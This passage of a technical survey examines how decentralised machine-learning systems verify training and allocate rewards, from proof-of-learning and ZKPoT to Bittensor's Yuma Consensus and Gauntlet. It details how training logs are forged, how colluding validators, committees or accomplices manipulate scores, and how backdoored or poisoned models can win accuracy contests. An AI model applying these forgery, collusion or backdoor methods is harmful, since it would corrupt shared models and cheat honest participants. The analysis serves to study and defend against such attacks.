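An early proposal of this kind came from Turesson, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Proof-of-Useful-Work as Dual-Purpose Mechanism for Blockchain and AI*. Proof of useful work replaces the puzzles of proof of work, which consume a great deal of electricity and have no other purpose, with tasks that someone will pay for. Here the task is a machine-learning contest:

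1. A data provider publishes training examples with their answers and test examples without them. It also publishes the test answers in encrypted form, and only the committee can decrypt them.
2. Miners train models and submit hashes of their predictions for the test examples.
3. The committee signs submissions until the deadline, then decrypts the answers.
4. The miner with the best predictions writes a block. Some blocks later, it joins the committee in place of the longest-serving member.

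Each committee member holds a share of the key, and a set number of members can decrypt the answers together. Turesson and colleagues note that if that many collude, they can read the answers before the deadline and submit perfect predictions without training a model. If decryption takes six of nine members and six collude, they can win every contest. Once their winners begin to take seats, they fill the whole committee after nine more contests.

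A majority miner under proof of work has to keep paying for electricity to stay in control. Turesson and colleagues concede that a colluding committee could stay in control indefinitely with little effort. They expect its members not to cheat because exposure would reduce the value of their coins, but this cheating causes no fork for others to notice. Only the data provider would find out, when the model it paid for failed on new data. A larger committee would be harder to corrupt, as with BFLC, but the voting protocols slow down as members are added.

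### Proof-of-learning: checking part of the work

A perfect score is poor evidence of training if the answers may have leaked. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, looked for evidence in the training process instead. They had two uses in mind: settling disputes over who owns a model, and checking the work of untrusted machines in distributed training. While it trains, the prover keeps a log of

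- the model's parameters at regular intervals (checkpoints),
- the examples it used at each step, in order,
- hashes of those examples, and
- settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each step.

To check the log, a verifier loads a checkpoint W(t), repeats the next k steps with the same examples and compares its result W′(t+k) with the next checkpoint in the log. The interval passes if

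d(W′(t+k), W(t+k)) ≤ δ,

where d is a measure of distance and δ is the tolerance. The verifier has to allow some difference because graphics processors introduce small random errors, which grow as training continues. Jia and colleagues repeated a whole training run on CIFAR-10 with the same starting parameters and the same order of examples. The repeat ended up almost as far from the original (96% of the distance) as a model trained independently. Software settings that limit randomness reduced this to 57%, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. When the verifier repeated only one step at a time, the difference was about 0.1%.

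Repeating every interval would cost as much as the training. Jia and colleagues therefore have the verifier check only the largest updates in each pass through the data, on the theory that a forged log will contain abrupt jumps. Their CIFAR-10 run had 200 passes of 390 steps, or 78,000 steps in total, and the network had about 270,000 parameters. If the verifier checks one interval per pass, the costs work out as follows:

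| Steps between checkpoints | Checkpoints | Storage at four bytes per parameter | Steps to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 390 | 200 | 0.2 GB | 78,000 (100%) |
| 100 | 780 | 0.8 GB | 20,000 (26%) |
| 10 | 7,800 | 8.4 GB | 2,000 (2.6%) |

Reducing the computation needed for checking thus requires more storage. The amount is manageable for a small neural network, but a single checkpoint of a model with 72 billion parameters would take up 288 GB, and 200 checkpoints would take up about 58 TB.

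The verifier also needs the training examples for every interval it checks. If it checks Q intervals of k steps in each of E passes, and a pass has S steps, Jia and colleagues calculate that the share of the data it can expect to see is

1 − (1 − Qk/S)^E.

With ten-step intervals, the verifier in the table repeats only 2.6% of the steps but sees 99.4% of the examples, because each pass shuffles the data. In a federated round with five local passes, the verifier would see about 12% of the examples, but checks in later rounds would soon reveal most of the rest. A hospital that joined federated learning to keep its records private could hardly accept this disclosure.

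A log also needs a believable starting point. Otherwise, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim that it had started from unusually lucky random parameters. Jia and colleagues test statistically whether the starting parameters look random. On CIFAR-10, a network failed this test after seven training steps on average. In federated learning, the starting point is easier to check because the ledger identifies the global model every client should have started from.

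### How the proofs were forged

Jia and colleagues analyzed particular attacks and argued that forging a log would take at least as much computation as training the model, but they gave no general proof. Later the same year, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presented false logs that passed the check and took less time to make than real ones. In some tests, the forger finished before the honest trainer despite using a much slower processor.

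Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this forgery depended on lenient settings. It worked on CIFAR-100 with 100 steps between checkpoints and a tolerance of 10%, but failed when they reduced both tenfold, which a verifier is free to do. They then created forgeries that worked across different settings and needed almost no computation, showing that stricter settings do not solve the problem.

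One weakness is the fixed tolerance. Suppose δ is 0.1, but the log records an update of size 0.01. Even if the verifier's own calculation gives an update of size 0.01 in exactly the opposite direction, the two results differ by only 0.02, so the interval passes. A log made up of tiny steps can therefore appear to lead from a random starting point to a copied model, although nobody has trained anything. Fang and colleagues propose a tolerance that shrinks with the update:

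δ = α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖),

where g is the logged update and g′ is the verifier's. With α = 1, the tolerance in the example falls to 0.01, and the false step fails. This rule stopped every attack known at the time, but Fang and colleagues could not prove that it was the best possible rule or that it would stop new attacks.

The other weakness is how the verifier chooses which updates to check. If it always picks the largest, a forger can do a small amount of genuine training with large updates and invent the rest. Fang and colleagues tested this attack against a verifier that checked the five largest updates in each pass, and the verifier never checked an invented one.

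Choosing intervals at random would remove this control, but random checks catch widespread forgery more reliably than a single false entry. With 100 steps between checkpoints and one random check per pass, a forger who falsifies one interval in each of ten passes is caught about 95% of the time, while one who falsifies a single interval is caught only 26% of the time. Someone trying to avoid the work of training would have to falsify much of the log, but someone slipping in poisoned data might need to falsify only a few intervals, particularly near the end.

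Even with better tolerances and sampling, there would be no proof that someone who already has the finished model cannot find a valid training path to it with less computation than training requires. Fang and colleagues found no practical attack of this kind, but they concluded that a provably secure version would require a better understanding of how neural networks learn. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still lists resistance to forgery among the unsolved problems.

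In a system that gives votes or block-writing rights for training, an attacker can gain control with little computation if training logs are easy to forge. The attacker could also give each of the five accounts from the free-riding example its own false log, so that they look like five separate trainers.

### Finding the first wrong step: Verde

A verifier would need no tolerance if all honest machines produced identical results. Gensyn, a company building a network for renting computing power, takes this approach in Verde (2025). Its software fixes the order of the arithmetic so that different processors give the same answer down to the last bit. At least two providers run the same training job, and if their results differ, a referee finds the first operation on which they disagree and recomputes only that operation.

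The referee finds the first step where two providers' records differ by repeatedly halving the range of steps to search. Suppose the providers start from the same model, train for 1,024 steps and finish with different models. Each recorded a hash of the model after every step, and the hashes first differ at step 700. The referee first compares the hashes for step 512, the midpoint. They match, so the error must come later, and the referee tries step 768. Those hashes differ, so it tries 640, then 704, 672, 688, 696, 700, 698 and 699. The hashes match at step 699 but not at step 700, so the error is in step 700. This takes ten comparisons, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the step consists of 4,096 operations, another 12 comparisons identify the disputed operation, and the referee repeats that one calculation to see which provider is wrong.

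A majority of dishonest providers cannot win such a dispute, because the referee decides by calculation rather than by counting votes. One honest provider is enough for the correct result to win, but if all the providers collude and submit the same false result, there is no dispute to settle. The method also at least doubles the computation needed for training, and every provider needs the data, so it suits public datasets better than private ones such as hospital records.

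Turesson and colleagues describe a similar dispute process in TrueBit, an earlier system for general computation, but considered it too inefficient for large machine-learning tasks. In PoGO (Proof of Gradient Optimization), a 2025 design, miners earn blocks by reducing a model's loss, and verifiers check samples of the work instead of repeating all of it. Like random checks of a training log, this can expose large-scale cheating but still miss a small alteration.

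### Proving accuracy without showing the model: ZKPoT

A cryptographic proof of the entire training run would rule out forgery, but Zhang, Liu and their co-authors considered the extra computation overwhelming. Fu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Consensus for Blockchain-Secured Federated Learning*, prove only how accurate the finished model is. Their system, ZKPoT (Zero-Knowledge Proof of Training), works like this:

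1. Each client trains the global model on its own data, converts the parameters to whole numbers and sends the task publisher a commitment to the resulting model.
2. The task publisher, the party that set up the training job, sends back the test images and their correct labels.
3. The client measures its model's accuracy and creates a zero-knowledge proof of the result.
4. The publisher ranks the claims by accuracy, and all clients check them from the top down. The first claim to receive yes votes from two thirds of the clients makes its sender the leader.
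5. The leader checks the remaining proofs, averages the models that are accurate enough and records the new global model in a block.

The proof shows that the client committed to a model that classifies the stated number of test images correctly. Despite the system's name, the proof does not show that the client trained the model. A client could just as easily prove the accuracy of a model it received from an accomplice.

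Fu and colleagues tested the system with 100 clients, a third of them malicious. The attackers claimed higher accuracy than their models had reached, hoping to become leader and replace the global model with random numbers. Fu and colleagues report that these attackers had no effect on performance, but they give no accuracy figure for the attack, and the captions of the charts they cite as evidence describe the clients as honest.

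The result is plausible, because a false accuracy claim cannot pass the proof check. But an attacker doesn't need to lie if it can train the best model. One party with many accounts could pool the data from all of them and might often outperform honest clients that train alone. Even with models no better than anyone else's, attackers who made up a third of the clients would win about a third of the rounds, or 67 of the 200 in a full run.

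Fu and colleagues describe no check on the leader's average, and the other clients cannot simply repeat the calculation because the system hides their models from one another. Clients would notice if the leader published random numbers, but the leader could still leave out a rival's model or add a backdoor. A proof of correct averaging, like the one Lesaignoux and colleagues designed, could expose both.

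Attackers can also exploit the vote. With 100 clients, a leader needs 67 yes votes, so 34 attackers are enough to block any claim. They can vote against every honest client's claim until the list reaches one of their own. That claim can be truthful, so the honest clients approve it, and an attacker becomes leader without having the best model or submitting a false proof. Since every client can check the proofs, it could identify the false votes, and the system could penalise them as PoCQ does. A simpler solution would be to let every client accept the highest valid claim without a vote.

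The design also relies heavily on the publisher, which Fu and colleagues assume follows the protocol. The publisher withholds the test images until clients have committed to their models, but it could show them to an accomplice early. If it reused the images in the next round, every client could train on them, and accuracy would be a poor measure of performance on new data. The publisher also generates the keys for the proofs, and if it kept the secret random numbers from that step, it could forge proofs of any accuracy.

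In the 100-node tests, creating a proof took 195 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 168 seconds for MNIST, while checking one took about five seconds. Generating the keys took around 200 seconds, but the publisher has to do this only once for each type of model. These times are reasonable for small networks, but a model with 72 billion parameters is roughly 700,000 times larger than the MNIST network, which had about 100,000 weights.

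### The most accurate model can still have a backdoor

An accuracy contest can select a backdoored model because accuracy tests do not reveal backdoors. *Krum Federated Chain (KFC)* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2025) starts with Proof of Federated Learning, an existing design that divides clients into pools, each run by a miner. Each pool trains its own model, and the model with the highest accuracy on a shared validation set becomes the global model.

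The tests used 200 clients in three pools on handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST, and 100 clients in two pools on CIFAR-10. Malicious clients either mislabelled their data or planted a backdoor triggered by a small mark in the image, such as a cross. They also scaled up their updates to outweigh those of honest clients.

With only one attacker, the poisoned model lost the contest because a pool without an attacker reached higher accuracy. When each pool contained one attacker, every candidate was poisoned, and the winning model responded to the backdoor more than 80% of the time on average. García-Márquez and colleagues then added the Krum aggregation rule within each pool, which reduced the backdoor's success to a minimum and preserved accuracy on ordinary images.

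The contest alone works only if poisoning lowers accuracy. Among three equally accurate pools, one with a backdoor would win about a third of the time. Krum is a real improvement, but the test favored it. García-Márquez and colleagues configured it for one attacker per pool, the actual number, and the attackers' scaled-up updates should have stood out. The researchers acknowledge that more sophisticated backdoors need further testing.

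In the harder test, the malicious participants were clients and the miners were honest, although the paper describes "all the miners" as under attack. A dishonest miner could skip Krum and enter a backdoored model in the contest. The other miners check the model's claimed accuracy, but this would not reveal the backdoor.

ZKPoT and Proof of Federated Learning both use shared test data, whereas in *ZK-HybridFL* each node measures its model's loss on its own private examples and proves that it calculated the loss correctly. The node commits to the model and the examples beforehand, but it can still choose easy examples. Nodes prefer to build on earlier blocks with low losses, and a block becomes final once enough stake supports it through later blocks, so a misleading loss with a valid proof can increase a model's influence.

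The ledger in ZK-HybridFL is a branching network of blocks rather than a single chain, which allows an attack on the checking process. Honest nodes normally check the newest blocks that nobody has built on yet. Attackers can publish an invalid block and quickly build on it themselves, so that honest nodes would not normally check it. If honest nodes later build on its descendants, the invalid block gains support and may become final. To prevent this, nodes search for isolated blocks, recheck their proofs and report any that fail.

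A committee of trusted nodes, called oracles, settles these disputes, and more than two thirds of them must agree to remove a block. With nine oracles, removal takes seven votes, so three dishonest oracles can keep an invalid block in place, and seven can remove valid blocks. The oracles also generate the keys for the proofs, approve the starting blocks and check events before smart contracts act on them. The proofs reduce the need to trust individual nodes, but the system still depends heavily on this committee.

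### Correct training on bad data

Even a perfect proof of training shows only that someone did the calculation correctly. In Fung and colleagues' experiment, the attackers labelled 1s as 7s and then trained normally. They could have provided genuine training logs, and a verifier who repeated every step would have reached the same poisoned updates. In Verde, two honest providers given the same mislabelled images would agree on every operation, so the referee would have no dispute to resolve.

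Hashes of the examples prevent a client from replacing its data after training, but they do not show whether the labels are correct. If the training data is public, the system can at least choose the examples itself. Gauntlet, which scores contributions to language models trained over Bittensor, tests whether participants trained on the data assigned to them. This makes it harder for them to substitute poisoned examples, provided the assigned data is sound.

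## Manipulating scores and rewards: Bittensor's Yuma Consensus

A referee can settle a dispute over a calculation, but much machine-learning work has no single correct answer. Two careful judges can disagree about which of two chatbot replies is better, for example. Bittensor, a network that pays for AI work in its own token, TAO, therefore has validators score the work and weights their scores by stake. The combined scores determine who gets paid, so anyone who can manipulate them can divert TAO from rivals to their own accounts.

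### Subnets, miners and validators

Bittensor is divided into subnets, each a separate market for one task, such as generating images, predicting how proteins fold or training a language model. Maymin (2026), in *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets*, counted 128 of them, with up to 256 participants each. (Maymin co-owns a project on the network.) Miners do the subnet's task, and validators test the results and score each miner. Neither role involves producing the chain's blocks. Token holders who don't want to run a validator can delegate their stake to one, which votes with that stake and keeps a commission on the earnings.

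The payments, called emissions, are newly created tokens. The network creates 0.5 TAO every 12 seconds, or about $1.2 million a day at March 2026 prices. Before December 2025, the rate was twice as high. Within a subnet, 41% goes to miners, 41% to validators and their delegators, and 18% to the subnet's owner. Until February 2025, the 64 largest validators decided how much each subnet received. A redesign then gave every subnet its own token and let investors decide. Since November 2025, a subnet's share has depended on how much TAO investors move into it, minus what they take out.

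### How scores become pay

Every 360 blocks, or about 72 minutes, the chain runs a procedure called Yuma Consensus on each subnet's scores. Let Wᵢⱼ be the score, or weight, that validator i gives miner j. Each validator's weights add up to 1, and Sᵢ is the validator's share of the stake. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* sets out the calculation:

1. For each miner, find the highest weight that validators with at least a share κ of the stake support: W̄ⱼ = the largest w for which the stakes of all validators with Wᵢⱼ ≥ w add up to at least κ. With κ at its usual value of 0.5, this is a median weighted by stake.
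2. Cut every weight above that level down to it, which is called clipping: Ŵᵢⱼ = min(Wᵢⱼ, W̄ⱼ).
3. Add up each miner's clipped weights in proportion to stake, Rⱼ = Σᵢ SᵢŴᵢⱼ, and pay the miner the share Iⱼ = Rⱼ / Σₖ Rₖ.
4. Give each validator a bond with each miner, which works like a shareholding: ΔBᵢⱼ = SᵢW̃ᵢⱼ / Σₖ SₖW̃ₖⱼ. Here W̃ᵢⱼ = (1 − β)Wᵢⱼ + βŴᵢⱼ, and the penalty β is 1 by default, so anything above the consensus weight earns no bond.
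5. Blend the new bond with the old one: Bᵢⱼ(t) = αΔBᵢⱼ + (1 − α)Bᵢⱼ(t − 1), with α typically 10%.
6. Pay each validator a dividend on its bonds: Dᵢ = Σⱼ BᵢⱼIⱼ.

A validator thus earns most by backing miners that the other validators, weighted by stake, also rate highly. When β is 1 and the scores stay the same for a while, the last three steps make each validator's dividend proportional to its stake multiplied by its trust, which is the sum of its weights after clipping. If clipping leaves all of a validator's weights unchanged, its trust is 1.

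Suppose two honest validators hold 35% and 25% of the stake, and a colluding group that votes as one holds the other 40%. The group owns one of the subnet's two miners. The honest validators give that miner 0.1 and its rival 0.9, while the group gives its own miner 0.9 and the rival 0.1. Only 40% of the stake supports 0.9 for the group's miner, so the chain clips the group's score to 0.1. Now let the group hold 51%, with 29% and 20% left for the honest validators:

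| | Group holds 40% | Group holds 51% |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus weight of the group's miner | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Consensus weight of the rival | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Share of miners' pay going to the group's miner | 14.7% | 83.6% |
| Share of dividends going to the group | 11.8% | 83.9% |

If the group lies with 40% of the stake, it collects far less in dividends than its stake would otherwise earn. A plain average weighted by stake would have given its miner 42% of the pay. With 51%, the group's score of 0.9 stands, and the chain instead clips the honest validators' 0.9 for the rival. The honest validators then lose most of their dividends for telling the truth, much as the honest voters in FLock lost their deposits once the bloc had recruited a fifth member. Yuma Consensus takes only future income, though, so validators keep the tokens they already hold.

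The penalty also takes effect slowly. With α at 10%, old bonds lose half their influence in about seven rounds, or eight hours, so a validator that has built up a good record keeps earning from it for a while after it starts to lie.

### What a minority can still do

In the 40% case, the group's miner received 14.7% of the pay, although its consensus weight was only 0.1. Clipping only lowers scores that are too high, so the group's score of 0.1 for the rival still reduced the rival's total.

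This leaves room for bad-mouthing. Bittensor's documentation is correct that a minority cannot lower an honest miner's consensus weight, but the minority can lower the miner's pay. Suppose the honest 60% of the stake scores two equally good miners at 0.5 each, while the other 40% gives the first miner 0 and the second 1. Both consensus weights stay at 0.5, but the first miner's share of the pay falls from 50% to 37.5%. The minority's share of the dividends also falls, from 40% to 25%, but someone who wants to drive out a competitor might accept that loss.

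A group also does not need a majority at the start. The network's founding paper, *BitTensor* (Rao, Steeves and colleagues, 2021), claimed that an earlier scoring rule could resist collusion by up to half of the network's stake. In a short simulation, a group that began with 49% of the stake had almost none left after 100 rounds. But the simulation treated the group and the honest participants as separate camps, whereas a cleverer group would also do some useful work and earn votes from honest participants.

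Bittensor's current documentation takes this into account in simulations of networks with 512 participants, 64 of them validators, where honest validators hold 60% of the stake. If validators on the same side agree perfectly, honest miners must do 60% of the useful work to stop the honest side's share of the stake from shrinking as new tokens arrive. The required share rises to 67% if the validators' scores vary with a standard deviation of 20% of the average score, and to 73% at 40%, because more disagreement makes manipulation easier to hide. According to the documentation, the real variation is between 20% and 40%, and an attacker who has 40% of the stake and does at least 30% of the useful work could eventually gain a majority where disagreement is high.

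This is a version of the patient attack on BFLC and Biscotti, except that the attacker can slightly inflate its own scores while it builds up stake.

Changing κ doesn't remove the problem. Raising it to 0.6 would leave honest validators with less than 60% of the stake unprotected, even if honest miners did all the useful work. Lowering it to 0.4 would let smaller groups manipulate the scores. Paying validators more helps. In the simulations with high disagreement, honest miners had to do 82% of the useful work when validators received none of the emissions they share with miners, compared with 73% when validators received half.

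### Why copying can pay better than judging

Yuma Consensus pays validators for agreeing with one another, and their scores are public so that everyone can verify the payments. A validator can therefore agree without testing anything, by copying the other validators' scores or their consensus. This is called weight copying.

Opentensor, the foundation that developed Bittensor, analysed the incentive in a working paper. Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024) considers a single round in which the other validators' scores are fixed. Suppose a validator with stake S gives a miner the weight w, and let K be the sum of the other validators' stakes multiplied by their weights for that miner. The validator's new bond is

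ΔB = Sw / (Sw + K),

and its rate of change with w is SK / (Sw + K)², which is always positive. Raising w therefore increases the dividend until w reaches the consensus weight. Beyond that point, clipping removes the gain. The paper concludes that a validator maximises its dividend for the round by reporting exactly the consensus weight for every miner, whatever its own tests show.

The proof assumes that the penalty β is 1 and that the validator's scores don't affect how much the miners earn. The second assumption is reasonable for a small validator but not for one with a third of the stake.

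An honest validator, by contrast, loses money whenever its judgement differs from the majority's. Suppose three honest validators with equal stakes score three miners differently, and a copier with a very small stake submits the consensus:

| | Miner 1 | Miner 2 | Miner 3 | Trust (total after clipping) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validator A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Validator B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
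| Validator C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Consensus weight | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | – |
| Copier | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.9 |

The copier earns 12.5% more per token than any validator that did the work, and it has no testing costs. According to Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, many large copiers used this method and out-earned every honest validator. Their higher returns would also attract delegators, whose stake would give the copiers more votes.

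Copying weakens the protection that many separate judges are supposed to provide, even though it usually starts without any intent to harm. If validators holding most of the stake copy others' scores, a few validators do all the real testing. Bad miners then last longer, and good new ones take longer to be recognized.

### Hiding the scores: commit-reveal

Opentensor's remedy was to hide the scores until they were out of date. In the 2024 version, as in DICE, validators published a hash of their scores by a deadline and revealed the scores afterwards. If a validator's scores didn't match its hash, or it revealed nothing, its scores from the previous round stayed in force. The hash also covered a random number, because otherwise a validator that repeated its scores would have published the same hash again, and a copier could have recognized the hash and known the scores.

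Opentensor proved that copying can lose money under this scheme, but only in a special case. In the proof, the correct scores are picked at random each round from two equally likely possibilities, so a copier that sees only the last round's scores is wrong half of the time. If each mistake costs the copier more than ε, it loses more than ε/2 per round on average, and honest testing pays better as long as it costs less than ε/2 per round. Real miners rarely change so abruptly, and when they don't change, the last round's scores are as accurate as new ones.

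To see what would happen in practice, Opentensor took about 46 hours of real scores and stakes from 30 subnets in May 2024 and added an artificial validator with 5% of the stake, which always submitted the latest consensus it could see. The researchers then lengthened the hiding period and compared the copier's dividends per token with those of the median validator. This is the shortest period that pushed the copier below the median:

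| Hiding period needed | Subnets |
|---|---|
| 1.2 hours (one round) | 5 |
| 3.6 to 6 hours | 3 |
| 8.4 to 15.6 hours | 10 |
| 22.8 hours | 2 |
| None found, up to about a day | 10 |

Even on the 20 subnets where hiding worked, copying remained worthwhile. A validator that doesn't want to test miners can delegate its tokens to another validator and pay the standard 18% commission, so copying is the better choice unless it earns less than 82% of what the median validator earns. The copier's earnings did not fall that far on any of the 30 subnets, and on five of those where hiding worked, it still earned about 95% of the median. Opentensor expected such copiers to lose their delegators but remain on the network.

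Long hiding periods also put new miners at a disadvantage. A new miner earns nothing until validators' scores for it become public, and Bittensor removes weak performers to make room for newcomers. New miners are safe from removal for a limited time, so Opentensor advised subnet owners to extend this protection by the length of the hiding period.

A companion paper, Opentensor's *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* (2024), proposes a method called liquid alpha, which lets bonds grow at a different rate for each miner, to reduce the rewards for copying stale scores. In a simulation with a sudden, large change in one miner's quality, liquid alpha cut the copier's share of the dividends by about a quarter, from 0.71% to 0.53%. When the change was small, the cut was only 6%, and from the eighth round onwards liquid alpha helped the copier. On historical data from eight subnets,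 it shortened the required hiding period by two to eight rounds.

Where validators still copy scores, the copying can help an attacker. Suppose a miner earns a score of 0.9 honestly and then begins to deliver harmful work. Accomplices with 25% of the stake keep giving the miner 0.9, and copiers with another 30% repeat the last consensus. Together they hold 55%, so the score stays at 0.9, even though validators with the other 45% have tested the new work and given it 0.1. Hiding the latest scores would not help, because the copiers only need the old ones. Repeating old scores can also protect an honest miner against a sudden attack.

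### The rules now in force

Each Bittensor subnet's owner currently chooses between two versions of Yuma Consensus. Bittensor's *yuma_version* lists them as version 2, the classic procedure described above, and version 3, called Yuma3. Both clip scores and pay miners in the same way, but they calculate validators' dividends differently.

In the classic version, stake is already part of each bond. Bittensor's *yuma3_enabled* explains that under Yuma3, bonds depend only on how a validator divides its weights, and the chain applies stake once at the end. Liquid alpha requires Yuma3. In Bittensor's example, a validator with 20% of the stake splits its score evenly between two miners, while the other 80% backs only the first. The smaller validator gets 20% of the dividends under the classic version and 14.3% under Yuma3. These figures appear to leave out clipping. With clipping and the full penalty,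 the smaller validator would get about 11% under either version. The choice of version makes little difference to the earlier example of collusion, in which the group would receive about 12% of the dividends with 40% of the stake and 85% with 51%.

Commit-reveal is now in its fourth version. In earlier versions, validators had to reveal their own scores, so they could wait to see everyone else's and withhold their own if they were far from the consensus. According to Bittensor's *Commit Reveal*, updated in August 2026, the chain now encrypts the scores so that nobody, including the validator that sent them, can read them until an outside network called Drand publishes the random value that unlocks them. The chain then decrypts the scores automatically. However, Bittensor's *commit_reveal_weights_enabled* still lists the older hash as an alternative, so a validator that uses it may be able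 to choose whether to reveal its scores.

The two pages also give different defaults for commit-reveal. In the first, it is off until the subnet's owner enables it, while in the second it is on for new subnets. Where it is on, the hiding period can be from one to 100 rounds, and Bittensor's *commit_reveal_period* gives the default as one. One round was long enough on only five of the 30 subnets in the 2024 simulation. The subnets and their tasks have changed since then, so owners would need to repeat the test on current data.

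### Who holds the stake

All of these defences assume that no dishonest group controls half of a subnet's stake. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) is the largest study of how stake is distributed. It analysed 6.66 million daily records from 121,567 wallets on 64 subnets, covering March 2023 to February 2025. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, which runs another decentralised AI project, so they have an interest in the result, but others can check the data, which come from Bittensor's public ledger.

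On the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. This figure overstates the imbalance among voters because it includes miners, who don't need much stake. Among validators alone, the median share was about 66%. On more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held enough stake to control the scores. Stake was generally less concentrated on larger and older subnets.

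Wallets are an imperfect measure of control. One party can own several, which would make control more concentrated than it looks, while a large validator may hold tokens on behalf of many delegators. Delegators can move their tokens if they notice misconduct, but until then the validator votes with all their tokens.

Lui and Sun also found that rewards followed stake much more closely than performance. Among validators, the correlation between stake and reward was 0.80 to 0.95, but the dividend formula makes a strong link inevitable. More surprisingly, miners' rewards had a correlation of 0.50 to 0.80 with stake and only 0.10 to 0.30 with performance. However, the study measured performance by Bittensor's own trust scores, which reflect agreement among validators. If validators copied one another or colluded, those scores would be a poor measure of the quality of the work.

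One proposed remedy is to cap the stake counted for each wallet at the 88th percentile. On past data, this raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. But a large holder could get around the cap with Sybil identities, unless the network charged or checked new validators.

The data end on February 12, 2025, the day before the redesign that gave each subnet its own token, and no later academic study seems to have repeated the measurement. FalconX's *State of Bittensor*, a 2026 report from a crypto broker written by the owner of a Bittensor data service, estimates that investors have staked only about 20% of circulating TAO in subnets. TAO Daily's *Taoswap Introduces New Subnet Indices to Measure Decentralization in Bittensor* describes a trading site that now shows how few holders could control each subnet, but neither source replaces a new study.

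The redesign may have made some subnets cheaper to capture. By Maymin's figures, all the subnet tokens together were worth about $1.4 billion in March 2026, an average of $11 million per subnet, and small subnets were worth much less. A buyer would have to pay more than the quoted price, because each subnet's tokens trade from a pool and their price rises as the pool empties. Buying half of the tokens in a pool quadruples their price. Even so, someone who wants to sabotage or steer a particular model might be able to afford to take over a small subnet.

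### How wrong scores reach a model

A false score changes a miner's payment without directly changing the model's parameters. It affects the model through miners' decisions about whether to stay and what to work on. Suppose a miner earns $1,000 a day and spends $900 on hardware. The bad-mouthing in the earlier example would cut its income by a quarter, to $750, and it would probably leave. If it was the only miner with a particular skill or kind of data, the subnet would lose that too. Miners that stay have a reason to produce whatever the dominant validators reward, even if it makes the model worse.

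Badly designed rewards can do similar damage even when validators score every model correctly. On Bittensor's subnet 9, each miner trained its own complete language model, and the miner with the best model took the rewards. By August 2024 this had produced models with up to 14 billion parameters, some of which outperformed older models such as Falcon-7B. But Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, report that the winner-takes-all rule "encouraged model hoarding". A miner that shared an improvement would have helped its rivals take the whole prize, so the rule discouraged the cooperation that the subnet needed. Subnet 9 was also one of the ten on which Opentensor found no hiding period that made copying unprofitable, possibly because a leading model could keep its place for days, so old scores remained accurate.

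Quinque and colleagues at the AI company Macrocosmos designed IOTA to replace this contest with a single model that the miners train together. Each miner handles a few layers of the network and earns a fixed amount for every backward pass, the calculation that determines how the parameters should change. A validator checks randomly chosen miners without warning by repeating part of their work and comparing the results. Miners no longer have a reason to hoard models, but they also have little reason to look for better training methods, because any departure from the prescribed calculation would fail the check.

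Scores still affect the model only indirectly in this design. A central coordinator lets a miner's work into the shared model once the miner has processed enough data, regardless of its score. But miners also merge the work, which gives them a direct way to change parameters. The system divides each layer's parameters into as many pieces as there are pairs of miners, and both members of a pair average the same piece. If their results differ, at least one of them is wrong. In a simulated group of 50 miners, comparing results this way exposed all ten that submitted false ones.

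The check fails when both miners in a pair collude and submit the same false result. Ten colluding miners out of 50 form 45 of the 1,225 pairs, so they could rewrite 3.7% of the layer's parameters without contradicting each other. Quinque and colleagues argue that miners can't collude because each knows only its own assignments, but accomplices could compare theirs.

If the scores also determined which updates entered the model, a group with a majority of a subnet's stake could exclude honest miners' work in the same round, instead of waiting for those miners to lose money and leave.

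## Who selects the updates in a live language-model run: Gauntlet and Covenant-72B

On Templar, Bittensor's subnet 3, a miner's score determines both whether its update enters the model and how much the miner earns. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes the scoring system, Gauntlet, and a run that used it to train a 1.2-billion-parameter language model. Anyone could register as a miner without approval or identification. The paper's co-authors include Samuel Dare, founder of the company (now called Covenant AI) behind the subnet, and Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves. The two later fell out publicly over control of the network.

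### How Gauntlet scores a miner

A round goes as follows:

1. Each miner trains the current model on text that includes a portion assigned to it, then compresses the resulting pseudo-gradient.
2. During a short window at the end of the round, it uploads this update to its own cloud storage. The key for reading the storage is on the blockchain, so everyone can download the file.
3. A validator runs quick checks on many miners and a slower test on a small random group.
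4. The validator revises the miners' scores and regularly posts them to the chain.
5. The miners download the updates of the top-ranked miners, average them and apply the result to their own copies of the model.

The slower test measures how much an update improves the model:

LossScore(Δ, D) = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D).

Here θ is the current model, Δ the miner's update, D a random sample of the training data and L the model's loss on that sample. The step size β is smaller than the one used in training, because a single update is noisier than an average of many. If an update reduces the loss from 2.500 to 2.496, its LossScore is 0.004. A harmful update usually gets a negative score.

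These scores vary a lot from one round to the next, even for a miner that changes nothing, but the order of miners within a round is more reliable. The validator therefore ranks the miners it has just tested and feeds the ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer contests. This produces a long-term LossRating for each miner, although the validator tests only a few at a time.

A miner that copied a good update would also get a good LossRating. To catch copiers, the validator compares the update's LossScore on the miner's assigned data with its LossScore on random data, and keeps a running average μ of the results:

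μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) · sign(LossScore on assigned data − LossScore on random data).

An update should help most on the text it was trained on, so an honest miner usually gets +1. A copied update was not trained on the copier's assigned text, so it helps no more there than on random text, and the copier gets +1 about half of the time and −1 otherwise. If γ is 0.9, a miner that starts from zero and passes ten tests in a row reaches a μ of about 0.65, while a copier stays near zero.

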